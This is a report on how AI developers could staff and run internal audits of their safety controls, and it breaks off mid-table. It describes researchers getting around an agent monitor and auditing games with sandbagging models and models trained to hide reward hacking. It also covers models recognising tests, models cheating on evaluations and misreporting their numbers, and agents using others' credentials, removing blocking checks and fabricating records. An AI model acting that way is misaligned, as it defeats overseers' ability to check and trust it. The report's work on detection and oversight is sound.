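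Z.ai gave the only staffing figure in the Institute's 2025 comparison of risk governance, reporting 20 to 30 full-time technical staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. It chose not to disclose what those teams were responsible for. At least some of these staff are first line, because post-training shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. The evaluation team might be second line if it can object to a release. Z.ai also said it has a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk.

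Alibaba Cloud divides the work between the team behind its Qwen models and Alibaba's security team, which may separate the first line from the second. The Institute found no public governance structure at DeepSeek.

The Future of Life Institute attributes the three companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation and criticises the companies for deferring to government guidance on the most extreme risks. A company that answers mainly to its regulator has less reason to publish a framework for foreign readers, and may tell officials about checks that it does not describe in public. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba Cloud returned the Institute's survey, so outsiders have no good basis for judging whether the two companies' internal auditors examine AI safety.

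## How could a developer staff, schedule and secure its own safety audits?

OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring internal auditors, but their job advertisements leave unclear whether or how those auditors would examine safety measures. In separate papers on this question, Schuett argues that developers need an internal audit function, and Gomez and colleagues compare ways to staff it, schedule it and give it information.

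Both papers offer arguments about design, and neither reports results from a working internal safety audit at an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues' ratings of risks as low or high are their own judgements. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to hire good auditors.

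### Schuett's case, and events since

Schuett expects internal auditors to find weak risk management, because some shortcomings will stay hidden unless somebody looks for them. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research found ways around OpenAI's agent monitor within three weeks, which supports this point. But they were outside researchers with unusual technical skill, so their success is weaker evidence of what an in-house audit team would find.

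He also expects auditors to give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. Directors need this more now than when he wrote, because the EU Code and the White House Accord both give boards a part in overseeing safety.

Schuett sees another benefit in that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. He imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her. She might trust an auditor more than a manager, and the information would stay inside the company. Schuett admits that internal auditors do not typically do this. Still, an auditor would have an advantage over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives such reports but may have approved the release in question.

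Schuett concedes that audits add friction, that their value depends on the people who do them, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. To counter that influence, he proposes that outsiders check the company too. Anthropic aims to have independent outside parties review its risk reports, which would help if they also reviewed its internal auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is not independent enough to provide credible assurance. The public therefore has good reason not to rely on it alone, though a board has less reason to dismiss it because the auditor answers to the board.

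### In-house, co-sourced or outsourced?

A developer can employ all its auditors or hire an outside firm to do everything. It can also co-source the work, which means that an internal chief audit executive runs the function and brings in specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues rate the risks of each arrangement as follows:

| Arrangement | Risk to independence | Risk of lacking expertise | Risk to secrecy |
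|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High |

In-house auditors work on the company's own secured systems and stay long enough to see whether last year's repairs lasted. But outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. The best-qualified recruits may also come from the teams they would audit, and would then have to wait before auditing their old work.

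An outside firm can start quickly and brings established methods. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Monzo, a British online bank that outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later split the work between outside and in-house auditors, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024. An AI developer might find it hard to outsource all its internal audit, because it would have to share its most sensitive information with the firm or accept a shallower audit. The firm may also have a conflict of interest if it sells the developer consulting or software.

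Gomez and colleagues think co-sourcing offers the best balance, although it takes more coordination. Co-sourcing lets the chief audit executive keep the most sensitive material inside the company while specialists work from the executive's answers. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, in which METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but it limits the specialist to a desk review. The "low" rating for risk to independence is too generous in such cases, because the outsider depends on an employee's account of the evidence.

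In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) compare the firms a developer might bring in. They rate the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) high on compliance reviews and on handling sensitive information, but low on AI expertise. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had no experience of compliance reviews at the time. A developer could hire one of each, though Homewood and colleagues warn that joint teams can make it unclear who is accountable. The chief audit executive should therefore remain responsible for the conclusions.

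### How quickly does a finding go stale?

An audit finding describes a control as it was at the time of the audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors across industries typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two to three years. They cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three new models would appear between annual audits.

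Annual audits are reasonable for controls that change slowly, such as who approves a release and how a concern reaches the board. Quarterly audits give fresher results, but each can take weeks of interviews and document requests, often involving the same safety staff. Gomez and colleagues note that quarterly audits are rarely documented even in high-risk industries, and would reserve them for the period after a serious incident and for the controls that change fastest.

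An ad hoc review can answer an urgent question in six to eight weeks, for example after executives release a model without the required sign-off. It usually provides only limited assurance, and it may take up the time of the people trying to fix the problem.

In continuous auditing, software does the checking. A program could compare the network's record of agent sessions with the monitor's record every night and list any sessions the monitor missed. Once it works, it hardly interrupts anyone, but engineers have to maintain it and somebody has to audit it. If the safety team comes to depend on the auditors' program to find missing sessions, the auditors also lose some independence, because they are operating a control they should be judging. It would be better for the safety team to run the nightly comparison and for auditors to test whether it works.

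Brundage and colleagues suggest combining these schedules, with periodic audits of governance, reviews triggered by releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They also want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them changes. Suppose auditors find that the agent monitor catches 95% of planted violations at a certain alert threshold, and an engineer raises the threshold in March. Directors would then know that the finding no longer applies, even if the next audit is in November. It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to count, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus.

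### What auditors lose when they can't see something

Gomez and colleagues took their four kinds of information (structural, procedural, operational and technical) from Homewood and colleagues, who devised them for outside reviewers. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, is the least sensitive, and auditors need it to work out who is responsible for what, so there is little reason to restrict it.

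Procedural information is riskier to share because a description of a safeguard may help someone get around it. But auditors who have only the company's policies can't assess how a control or test should work, and procedural information lets them do so even without access to the model. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of how OpenAI tested whether attackers could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to a dangerous level. METR made recommendations about the method without access to the model's weights.

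Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, lets auditors compare the written procedure with what people do. But Homewood and colleagues warn that collecting it may lead staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to untraceable channels. Staff may fear retaliation, or worry that a written admission will later help someone sue the company for negligence. Auditors might therefore learn more from private interviews than from reading everyone's messages.

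Auditors need technical information, such as logs and evaluation results, to reach firm conclusions about models and the systems around them. Homewood and colleagues rate both system logs and model weights as highly confidential, so a developer that restricts all technical information equally may withhold the logs from auditors to protect the weights.

### Giving auditors access safely

Gomez and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the risk of a leak, and each makes some evidence harder to obtain.

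**Tiered access** gives each auditor only what their task requires. Generalists read policies and governance documents on the ordinary company network, while technical specialists examine material such as red-team logs in a more secure setting. This split may leave nobody able to see all the evidence. If a generalist reads in the board minutes that the monitor covers every agent, and a specialist finds in the logs that it doesn't, they will notice the contradiction only if they share their findings. At least one person, probably the chief audit executive, needs access to both sets of material.

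A **clean room** is an isolated computing environment where auditors can examine material but can't copy it, take screenshots or connect to the internet. To see the most sensitive material, they may have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. They can use only the tools and models the company has allowed into the environment, so they may be unable to run a test they think of partway through the audit. The company should also preserve the evidence there, because anyone who wants to repeat the work will have to go back to it.

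Gomez and colleagues recommend logging everything auditors do in a clean room. Brundage and colleagues want test environments to prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests, since a team that knows what auditors look for can prepare for it. A developer could address both concerns by having someone outside the audited team hold the session logs, which means the security team shouldn't hold the logs from an audit of its own work.

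**Time and rate limits** restrict how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve. OpenAI used both when it let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. These limits make bulk copying harder, but they also reduce the sample. An auditor who may read 40 agent runs a day for five days can examine 200. If the runs are chosen at random and none contains a failure, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 75 days without a failure at the same pace.

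Special hardware may eventually let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without the developer seeing the test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues say the trials have so far involved only small systems not in production use. For now, some material may be too sensitive to share by any of these methods. In that case, Gomez and colleagues advise auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

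### A year's plan for a small team

Suppose a developer has a chief audit executive and two auditors. After training, planning and administration, each auditor has 160 days a year for audits and the chief has 40. The board also pays for 60 days of work by outside specialists, which brings the total to 420. In their own sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allot 80 to 100 days to each audit, so this team can't test everything. It might divide its time like this:

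| What the team examines | Method | Days | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent monitor and review of its alerts | Test | 90 | Agents have gained new permissions since the last check |
| Evaluation of hacking ability | Test | 80 | The score decides which safeguards the next model gets |
| Access to model weights | Test | 60 | The company can't undo a theft |
| Incident register | Test | 50 | Auditors need the logs to find missing incidents |
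| Repairs promised after earlier audits | Test | 30 | A manager's statement doesn't prove that a repair works |
| Evaluation of biological risk | Paper | 20 | The team lacks the expertise to repeat it |
| Release approvals | Paper | 15 | The signed record is the main evidence |
| Channel for staff concerns | Paper and interviews | 15 | Few reports exist to sample |
| Safety framework | Paper | 10 | Auditors are checking what the rules cover |
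| Reserve for ad hoc reviews | Decide when needed | 50 | An incident may need quick attention |

The plan covers the model, the systems around it and the company's governance, but testing takes 310 of the 420 days. The monitor comes first because the developer relies on it every day. The audit of the hacking evaluation should happen between releases, so that staff have time to correct any fault before they use the score for another model. Outside specialists do half of that audit because one of the two auditors helped build the evaluation.

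The weakest part of the plan is the evaluation of biological risk. The possible harm is severe, but the team can spare only 20 days for an outside biologist to read the method and question the staff. The biologist might find a flaw in the design, but can't establish that the test gives the right answer. The chief audit executive should tell the board this and put a full test at the top of the list of audits to fund next.

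### Finding people, releasing models and keeping secrets

Schuett agrees with critics that few people know both AI and internal audit. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in audit. OpenAI seems to favour experienced auditors, and it expects its operations and compliance audit leader to use AI in testing and monitoring. It has also advertised for a compliance programme manager to automate assurance work with Codex, its coding agent.

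AI tools could help a small team search far more logs than it could read. But a tool built on the developer's own model might miss the same violations as the monitor, particularly if the two use similar models. Auditors should plant known violations to check the tool and read some of the logs themselves. They can also borrow expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical tasks for an outside audit, under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. Not every member needs both technical and auditing skills, as long as the team has both. A harder problem, which Schuett also raises, is that there is no established method for internal audits of advanced AI, so even a well-chosen team will have to invent much of its own.

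Another objection is that audits slow releases, and Schuett accepts that they might. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors could have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that a delay might also benefit the developer, because rushed releases can be expensive. He cites Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a poor example for safety audits, since an auditor checking access to model weights would not have noticed Bard's errors.

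Scheduling is a better answer. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to delay releases the most, while checks of logging, access and incident response are usually separate from the release process. In the plan above, only the two capability evaluations directly inform a launch decision. If auditors find that the hacking evaluation misses a dangerous ability, directors may well delay the launch, with good reason.

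Auditors could also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, though that figure is not specific to auditors. They also report that an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a compliance review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. Employing auditors directly avoids sending files to another company, but it adds insiders with unusually wide access.

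Homewood and colleagues recommend vetting reviewers much as a company vets its staff, recording which files they open, and dividing sensitive work between them. They think reviews may improve security overall because reviewers find weaknesses that the company can fix, but they have no measurements to show this. The audit report also needs protection because it may list unrepaired faults. If auditors discover how an agent can avoid the monitor, they should immediately tell the board about the gap and its severity, but keep the instructions for exploiting it in the clean room until engineers have fixed it.

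## What does direct testing of an AI developer's safety controls involve?

The small audit team in the year's plan would spend most of its time on testing, and its methods would depend on what it was examining. An auditor can run a model, or set off an alarm and see who responds, but can examine a board's decision only through records and people's memories of it.

### Models, systems and governance

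Gomez and colleagues divide safety audits into three levels. A model-level audit examines what a model can do and how it behaves. The auditor might repeat a test of dangerous capabilities, or attack the classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests and answers. This gives the most direct evidence about the danger, but a badly designed test can mislead. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, by Kumari, reports that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates can mislead in this way. A model that refuses every question about suicide may score well on refusals and still fail a person in distress. Another model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply after several follow-up questions. Anthropic therefore simulates whole conversations, and fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

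A system-level audit covers the technology and teams around the model, such as access controls, logs, monitors and the staff who respond to incidents. The auditor tests the controls in the live environment, for example by running a harmless drill and checking whether the log recorded it, whether the monitor raised an alert, and how long staff took to stop the agent. Auditors with a background in IT or security can do much of this without being experts on AI.

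A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, what information they have, and whether anyone can stop a release. Gomez and colleagues expect auditors to rely mainly on interviews, documents and walkthroughs at this level, so it is the closest of the three to desk review. But an auditor can still test a governance control by following real decisions through it. For example, Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for a documented case in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a release. If there is no such case in three years, the auditor has to find out whether no model came close to a threshold or executives ignored the framework whenever it was inconvenient.

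Gomez and colleagues rate the levels as follows:

| Level | How fast findings go stale | Cost | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast | High | Whether a thief could copy the weights |
| System | Moderately fast | Medium | How often attacks on the model succeed |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Whether the technical safeguards work |

A board that commissions little besides governance audits could miss failures in the controls themselves, even though these audits are cheap and their findings last. Gomez and colleagues cite the American credit agency Equifax as a warning. It had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities. An auditor who read only the policies could have given the company a good report.

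### Checking a claim that a model can't hack

Suppose a developer released a model last month after its safety team reported that the model could not break into a company's network without expert help. The team based this on a test in which the model solved 14 of 40 tasks on practice networks. The developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for a model that solves at least half of the tasks. The developer will use the same test for its next model, and the chief audit executive sends an auditor to check the test.

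The auditor first needs to know what result would have disproved the claim. Here the framework gives a number, but many thresholds are vaguer. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biological threshold, but wanted to know what kind of higher score would have reached it. If an auditor can't tell either, she should report that first, because rerunning the test would not settle whether the claim is true.

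Next she confirms which model the team tested. She can compute a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, for both the tested weights and the weights customers use, and compare the two. She also checks the model's standing instructions, tools and filters, since the same weights can score differently with different settings. Tested and released versions do sometimes differ. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That difference made the test more cautious, but testing a weaker version than the released one could hide a danger. In this example, the hashes and settings match.

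She then reads the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did in each attempt. She focuses on the 26 failures because the claim depends on them. In four, the practice network crashed, and in three, the model refused to start. The crashes are not evidence that the model lacks the skill, and neither are the refusals, since an attacker might find a way around them.

An auditor has to read the commands the model ran as well as the model's own account of them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test for cheating in which Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, scored close to zero in almost every environment. The grading software had flagged some attempts, and peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders because the model's explanations sounded convincing. Closer inspection showed that the numbers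 the model claimed to use differed from those in its code.

The auditor also checks the scoring. In two of the failures, the model reached its target but the scoring program rejected the answer because of its format. The true score is therefore at least 16, and the seven attempts that crashed or ended in refusal could raise it to 23.

The successes need checking too, because some models exploit gaps in a test's scoring. The startup Gray Swan found rates of this from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which cites TechCrunch. A false success here would overstate the model's hacking ability, which is safer than understating it. But in a test of whether a model obeys restrictions, a false success would hide a fault. All 14 successes turn out to be genuine.

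A model can also fail a test because evaluators didn't try hard enough to bring out its ability, a process they call elicitation. The auditor checks how much time the model had, which tools and instructions it received, and how many attempts it made. The team allowed one attempt per task, but a real attacker can keep trying. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The framework doesn't specify how many attempts the threshold assumes, and the auditor should report this as a design flaw.

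With help from an outside specialist, she reruns part of the test. They repeat the four crashed attempts on a working network, and the three refused tasks with a version of the model that the developer has trained to refuse less. The model solves five of the seven, which brings the score to 21. They also rerun ten tasks chosen at random from the other 33. Nine give the same result, but the model fails one that it solved before. Since results vary between attempts, a score of 21 doesn't prove that the model is over the threshold, but the safety team can't claim that it is clearly under.

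Finally, the auditor compares her results with what the decision-makers were told. In its full report, the safety team gave the score of 14 and mentioned the crashes in an appendix. In a two-page summary for the executives who approved the release, it described the model as "well below" the threshold and left out the crashes. Nobody lied, but the executives didn't know that seven of the 40 results were unusable. A careful desk reviewer might have noticed the appendix, but only someone with the transcripts could have found the two correct answers that the program marked wrong.

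The auditor can tell the board that the evidence doesn't support the claim the company relied on, though she can't say that the model is capable of dangerous hacking. She can also say that it would be prudent to add the extra safeguards until the safety team repeats the whole test.

### Testing a log and a release approval

An auditor can test logs in the same way. Suppose the infrastructure team claims that its logs contain everything an investigator would need after an incident. The auditor asks a few engineers to have agents perform harmless actions at times she has written down, then looks for those actions in the log. If any are missing, she knows the log is incomplete without having to estimate from a sample.

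For the actions she finds, she checks whether the log has enough detail to reconstruct what happened. A line with a time and a program's name may not show why an agent ran the program. She also checks who can edit or delete entries, and how long the company keeps them. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, an imaginary developer deletes the relevant conversations under its normal retention rules before anyone investigates. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. They also recommend investigating near misses, where a control stopped an attack, to learn how attackers behave and how well the control worked.

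To test release approvals, the auditor should start with a list of the models that are running, including those only staff can use, because the file of signed approvals won't include a release that nobody approved. For each model, she checks that the approval came before the launch. She also checks that the hash of the approved version matches the hash of the released one, because engineers may have changed the model between approval and launch. If the executives approved the release on condition that a certain filter was on, she checks that the filter was on at launch.

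The auditor then reads the minutes for unresolved objections and talks to the people who raised them. Gomez and colleagues propose checking whether any release went ahead despite such objections, and comparing the decisions with the company's stated risk limits. An executive is entitled to overrule an objection, but if the minutes don't record why, the board can't tell whether the executive had a reason.

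### Does more access make a better audit?

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model prompts and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internals, such as its weights and the patterns of activity in its network. Grey-box access is between the two. Researchers have since hidden things in models to test whether auditors can find them.

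An early example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how its trainers rewarded it and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model, and three of them found it out (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The result was encouraging, but researchers can't repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

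Auditors did badly in a later game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The game tested whether they could recognise sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which performed below their true ability on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag, though they could have harmless oddities such as switching between languages. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

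In the first phase, this team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception inside the models, but it could not train them. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly identified the other three models as sandbaggers, so it classified only one of the five correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 examples of good answers. It then found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

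The score comes from a single team whose opponents set out to fool it, so it is a poor guide to how auditors would do with an ordinary model. The training results are more useful. Training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. Training sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters much less for the hacking claim, because the auditor needs to know how well the model can hack, whatever the reason for its low score, and an attacker who obtained the weights could train it too. She therefore has good reason to ask for permission and computing power to train a copy of the model.

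*AuditBench* is a larger successor that replaces the human auditors with AI. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some fake solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

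The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool. This was still a black-box tool. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than as a chat. Tools for looking inside the models helped with some targets but hurt results with others. They lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

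Casper and colleagues' warning therefore needs some qualification, because seeing inside a model doesn't automatically help an auditor learn more, at least when the auditor is a small AI agent that has trouble interpreting noisy readings. The success rates also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51.3% of the hidden behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that real faults could be harder to find, because such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model.

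However, some checks require internal access. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which the company suppressed one of a model's internal representations of being in a test, and the model then misbehaved moderately more often. An auditor who could only exchange messages with the model would have seen the better behaviour and could not have run that comparison.

### Four levels of assurance

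A board that reads "we tested the model" needs to know how much the tester could see. Brundage and colleagues devised four AI Assurance Levels for audits by outsiders. Each level specifies a length of time, a degree of access and what the auditor could still miss.

| Level | Time | Access | Can find | Could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model, and some internal information about it | Glaring gaps and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice |
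| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety cases, past incidents and interviews | Sloppy work and selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years | All models, training data and relevant messages, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
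| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

Auditors should word their conclusions to reflect the level of the audit. At level 1, an auditor might write, "We found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." This could be true because the model is harmless or because three weeks was too short to find the evidence. At level 2, the auditor might write that she reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The audit of the hacking claim is level 2 work, though it covers only one test.

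Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, level 3 possibly in early 2027, and level 4 possibly in late 2027. According to thezvi, Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI involves a team of six over four months. It is about as long as a level 2 audit and provides much of the same access. But Apollo is examining four specific claims, whereas a level 2 audit would also look at the company's practices more broadly.

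An internal auditor can't claim any of these levels, because they all require an outside auditor. At level 3, someone other than the company must also pay the auditor. But a well-placed employee could have level 3 access long before any outsider does. Internal auditors can borrow the most useful part of the scheme by ending each report with a list of what they accepted without checking. For the hacking claim, the auditor would write that she assumed the 40 tasks resemble real networks and that she didn't try to train the model to do better.

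### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, matters to auditors because the model may then behave differently. According to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the evaluator is no longer measuring its underlying tendencies and may mistakenly conclude that it is safe.

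The latest models often recognise when they are being tested. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, an AI investigator examines the model's internals for each transcript and an AI judge scores its evaluation awareness out of 10. A score of 6 or higher is supposed to mean that awareness of the test influenced something the model did. Anthropic reported such scores in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cited in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

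In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in an OpenAI test of whether agents respect warnings than in similar situations in real use. Researchers usually worry about the reverse, that a model will behave better in a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models stated in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

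The explanation seems to be that the models often misidentified the purpose of the test. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the genuine warning for a trick. In another experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its success rate substantially. They caution that they could only roughly match the test cases with real ones, and that six models are a small sample. The result also makes OpenAI's products look good, so it would be worth having an outsider repeat the work.

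peralice found a change in the more familiar direction. In a task with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely reacted to the same line, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

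An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every score by a fixed amount, because the error may go in either direction. She can ask the evaluation team to report results separately for attempts in which the model did and didn't mention a test. This helps only partly, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing test results with logs from real use is better, and internal auditors are well placed to do this because they can see both. Replaying real conversations is another option, but Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that models can recognise even these as tests if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent.

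### Rare behaviour and new models

Even a realistic test can be too small to catch rare behaviour. If an agent does something once in 100,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of including it. A developer whose agents complete 100,000 runs a day should expect that behaviour about once a day.

Evaluators may also fail to think of the situations in which a model misbehaves. In 2026, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (thezvi) reports that the company then observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations based on that behaviour, and strengthened the safeguards before letting staff use the model again. An auditor who had only repeated the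 original evaluations would have confirmed a misleading result, so there is good reason to review logs from internal use even when a model has passed every test.

OpenAI now also has AI agents with large computing budgets search for failures, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026). Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. A search like this is much more likely to find rare faults than a fixed set of questions is. But its results depend on the searchers' access and resources, and don't show how often a fault occurs in real use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) points out. If a board hears that a model fabricated a record during an adversarial audit, it should have someone search the logs for fabricated records before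 deciding how worried to be.

Findings about a model become outdated when the next model arrives, and the tests may too. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An auditor who runs last year's test on this year's model may see better behaviour only because the model has become better at recognising the test. To compare generations fairly, she needs to check how often each model recognised the test, and may need a new test that neither has seen.

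### When AI reads the evidence

*AuditBench* shows some of what can go wrong when auditors rely on AI tools to read transcripts and logs. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Summaries from a tool called Petri described this directly, but agents mistook it for a tendency to please the user. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. Human auditors can likewise rely too heavily on last year's audit report.

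According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that AI judges, which grade other models' answers, may overlook harmful information, favour long answers, or prefer models from the same company. A judge may pass an answer that contains harmful instructions because it also contains a safety warning. In a separate benchmark of how well AI can assess research proposals on AI safety, the model that Anthropic tested agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Grading a transcript is a different task, so this figure isn't an error rate for audits, and an auditor who uses an AI judge should measure the judge's own error rate. The auditor can have people grade a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the judge's decisions. The sample should include plenty that the judge passed, since nobody would otherwise look at those again.

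The preference for models from the same company is a particular problem for an internal auditor, because the obvious tool for reading Claude's transcripts at Anthropic is Claude. A rival's model might be more impartial, but the auditor can hardly send it confidential logs. She could instead run another developer's open-weight model on the company's own computers. That model would probably be less capable, so she would do best to use both it and Claude, and read the transcripts on which they disagree herself.

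## What can a reviewer learn from a developer's own reports?

Direct testing is slow and covers little. In the sample plan for a small team, the audit of one hacking evaluation took 80 of the team's 420 days for the year. A developer's argument that its models are safe may depend on dozens of claims about training, monitoring, security and staff. No audit team could test them all, but a desk reviewer can at least read the whole argument.

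Reviewing a developer's reports exposes fewer secrets than direct testing, because the reviewer doesn't need the model's weights or access to live systems. It can also reveal faults that a tester would miss. Suppose the safety team writes on page 12 of a risk report that the agent monitor covers every agent, but on page 40 that research agents run on a network the monitor can't reach. An auditor who tests the monitor on the main network may find that it works perfectly, but a careful reader will notice the contradiction.

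### Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for reports that the company's policy might later require, and concludes that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

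Their argument rests on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They then examine nine ways sabotage might lead to disaster, such as the model tampering with safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying its own weights out of the company.

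*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the work took about six months. Most of the later months went into asking staff who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. Bowman mentions that these questions exposed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the nine pathways. A board that demands a complete written argument may learn of some faults before any reviewer reads it.

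Two teams reviewed the report, one from inside Anthropic and one from METR, which had no financial relationship with the company.

| | Internal reviewers | METR |
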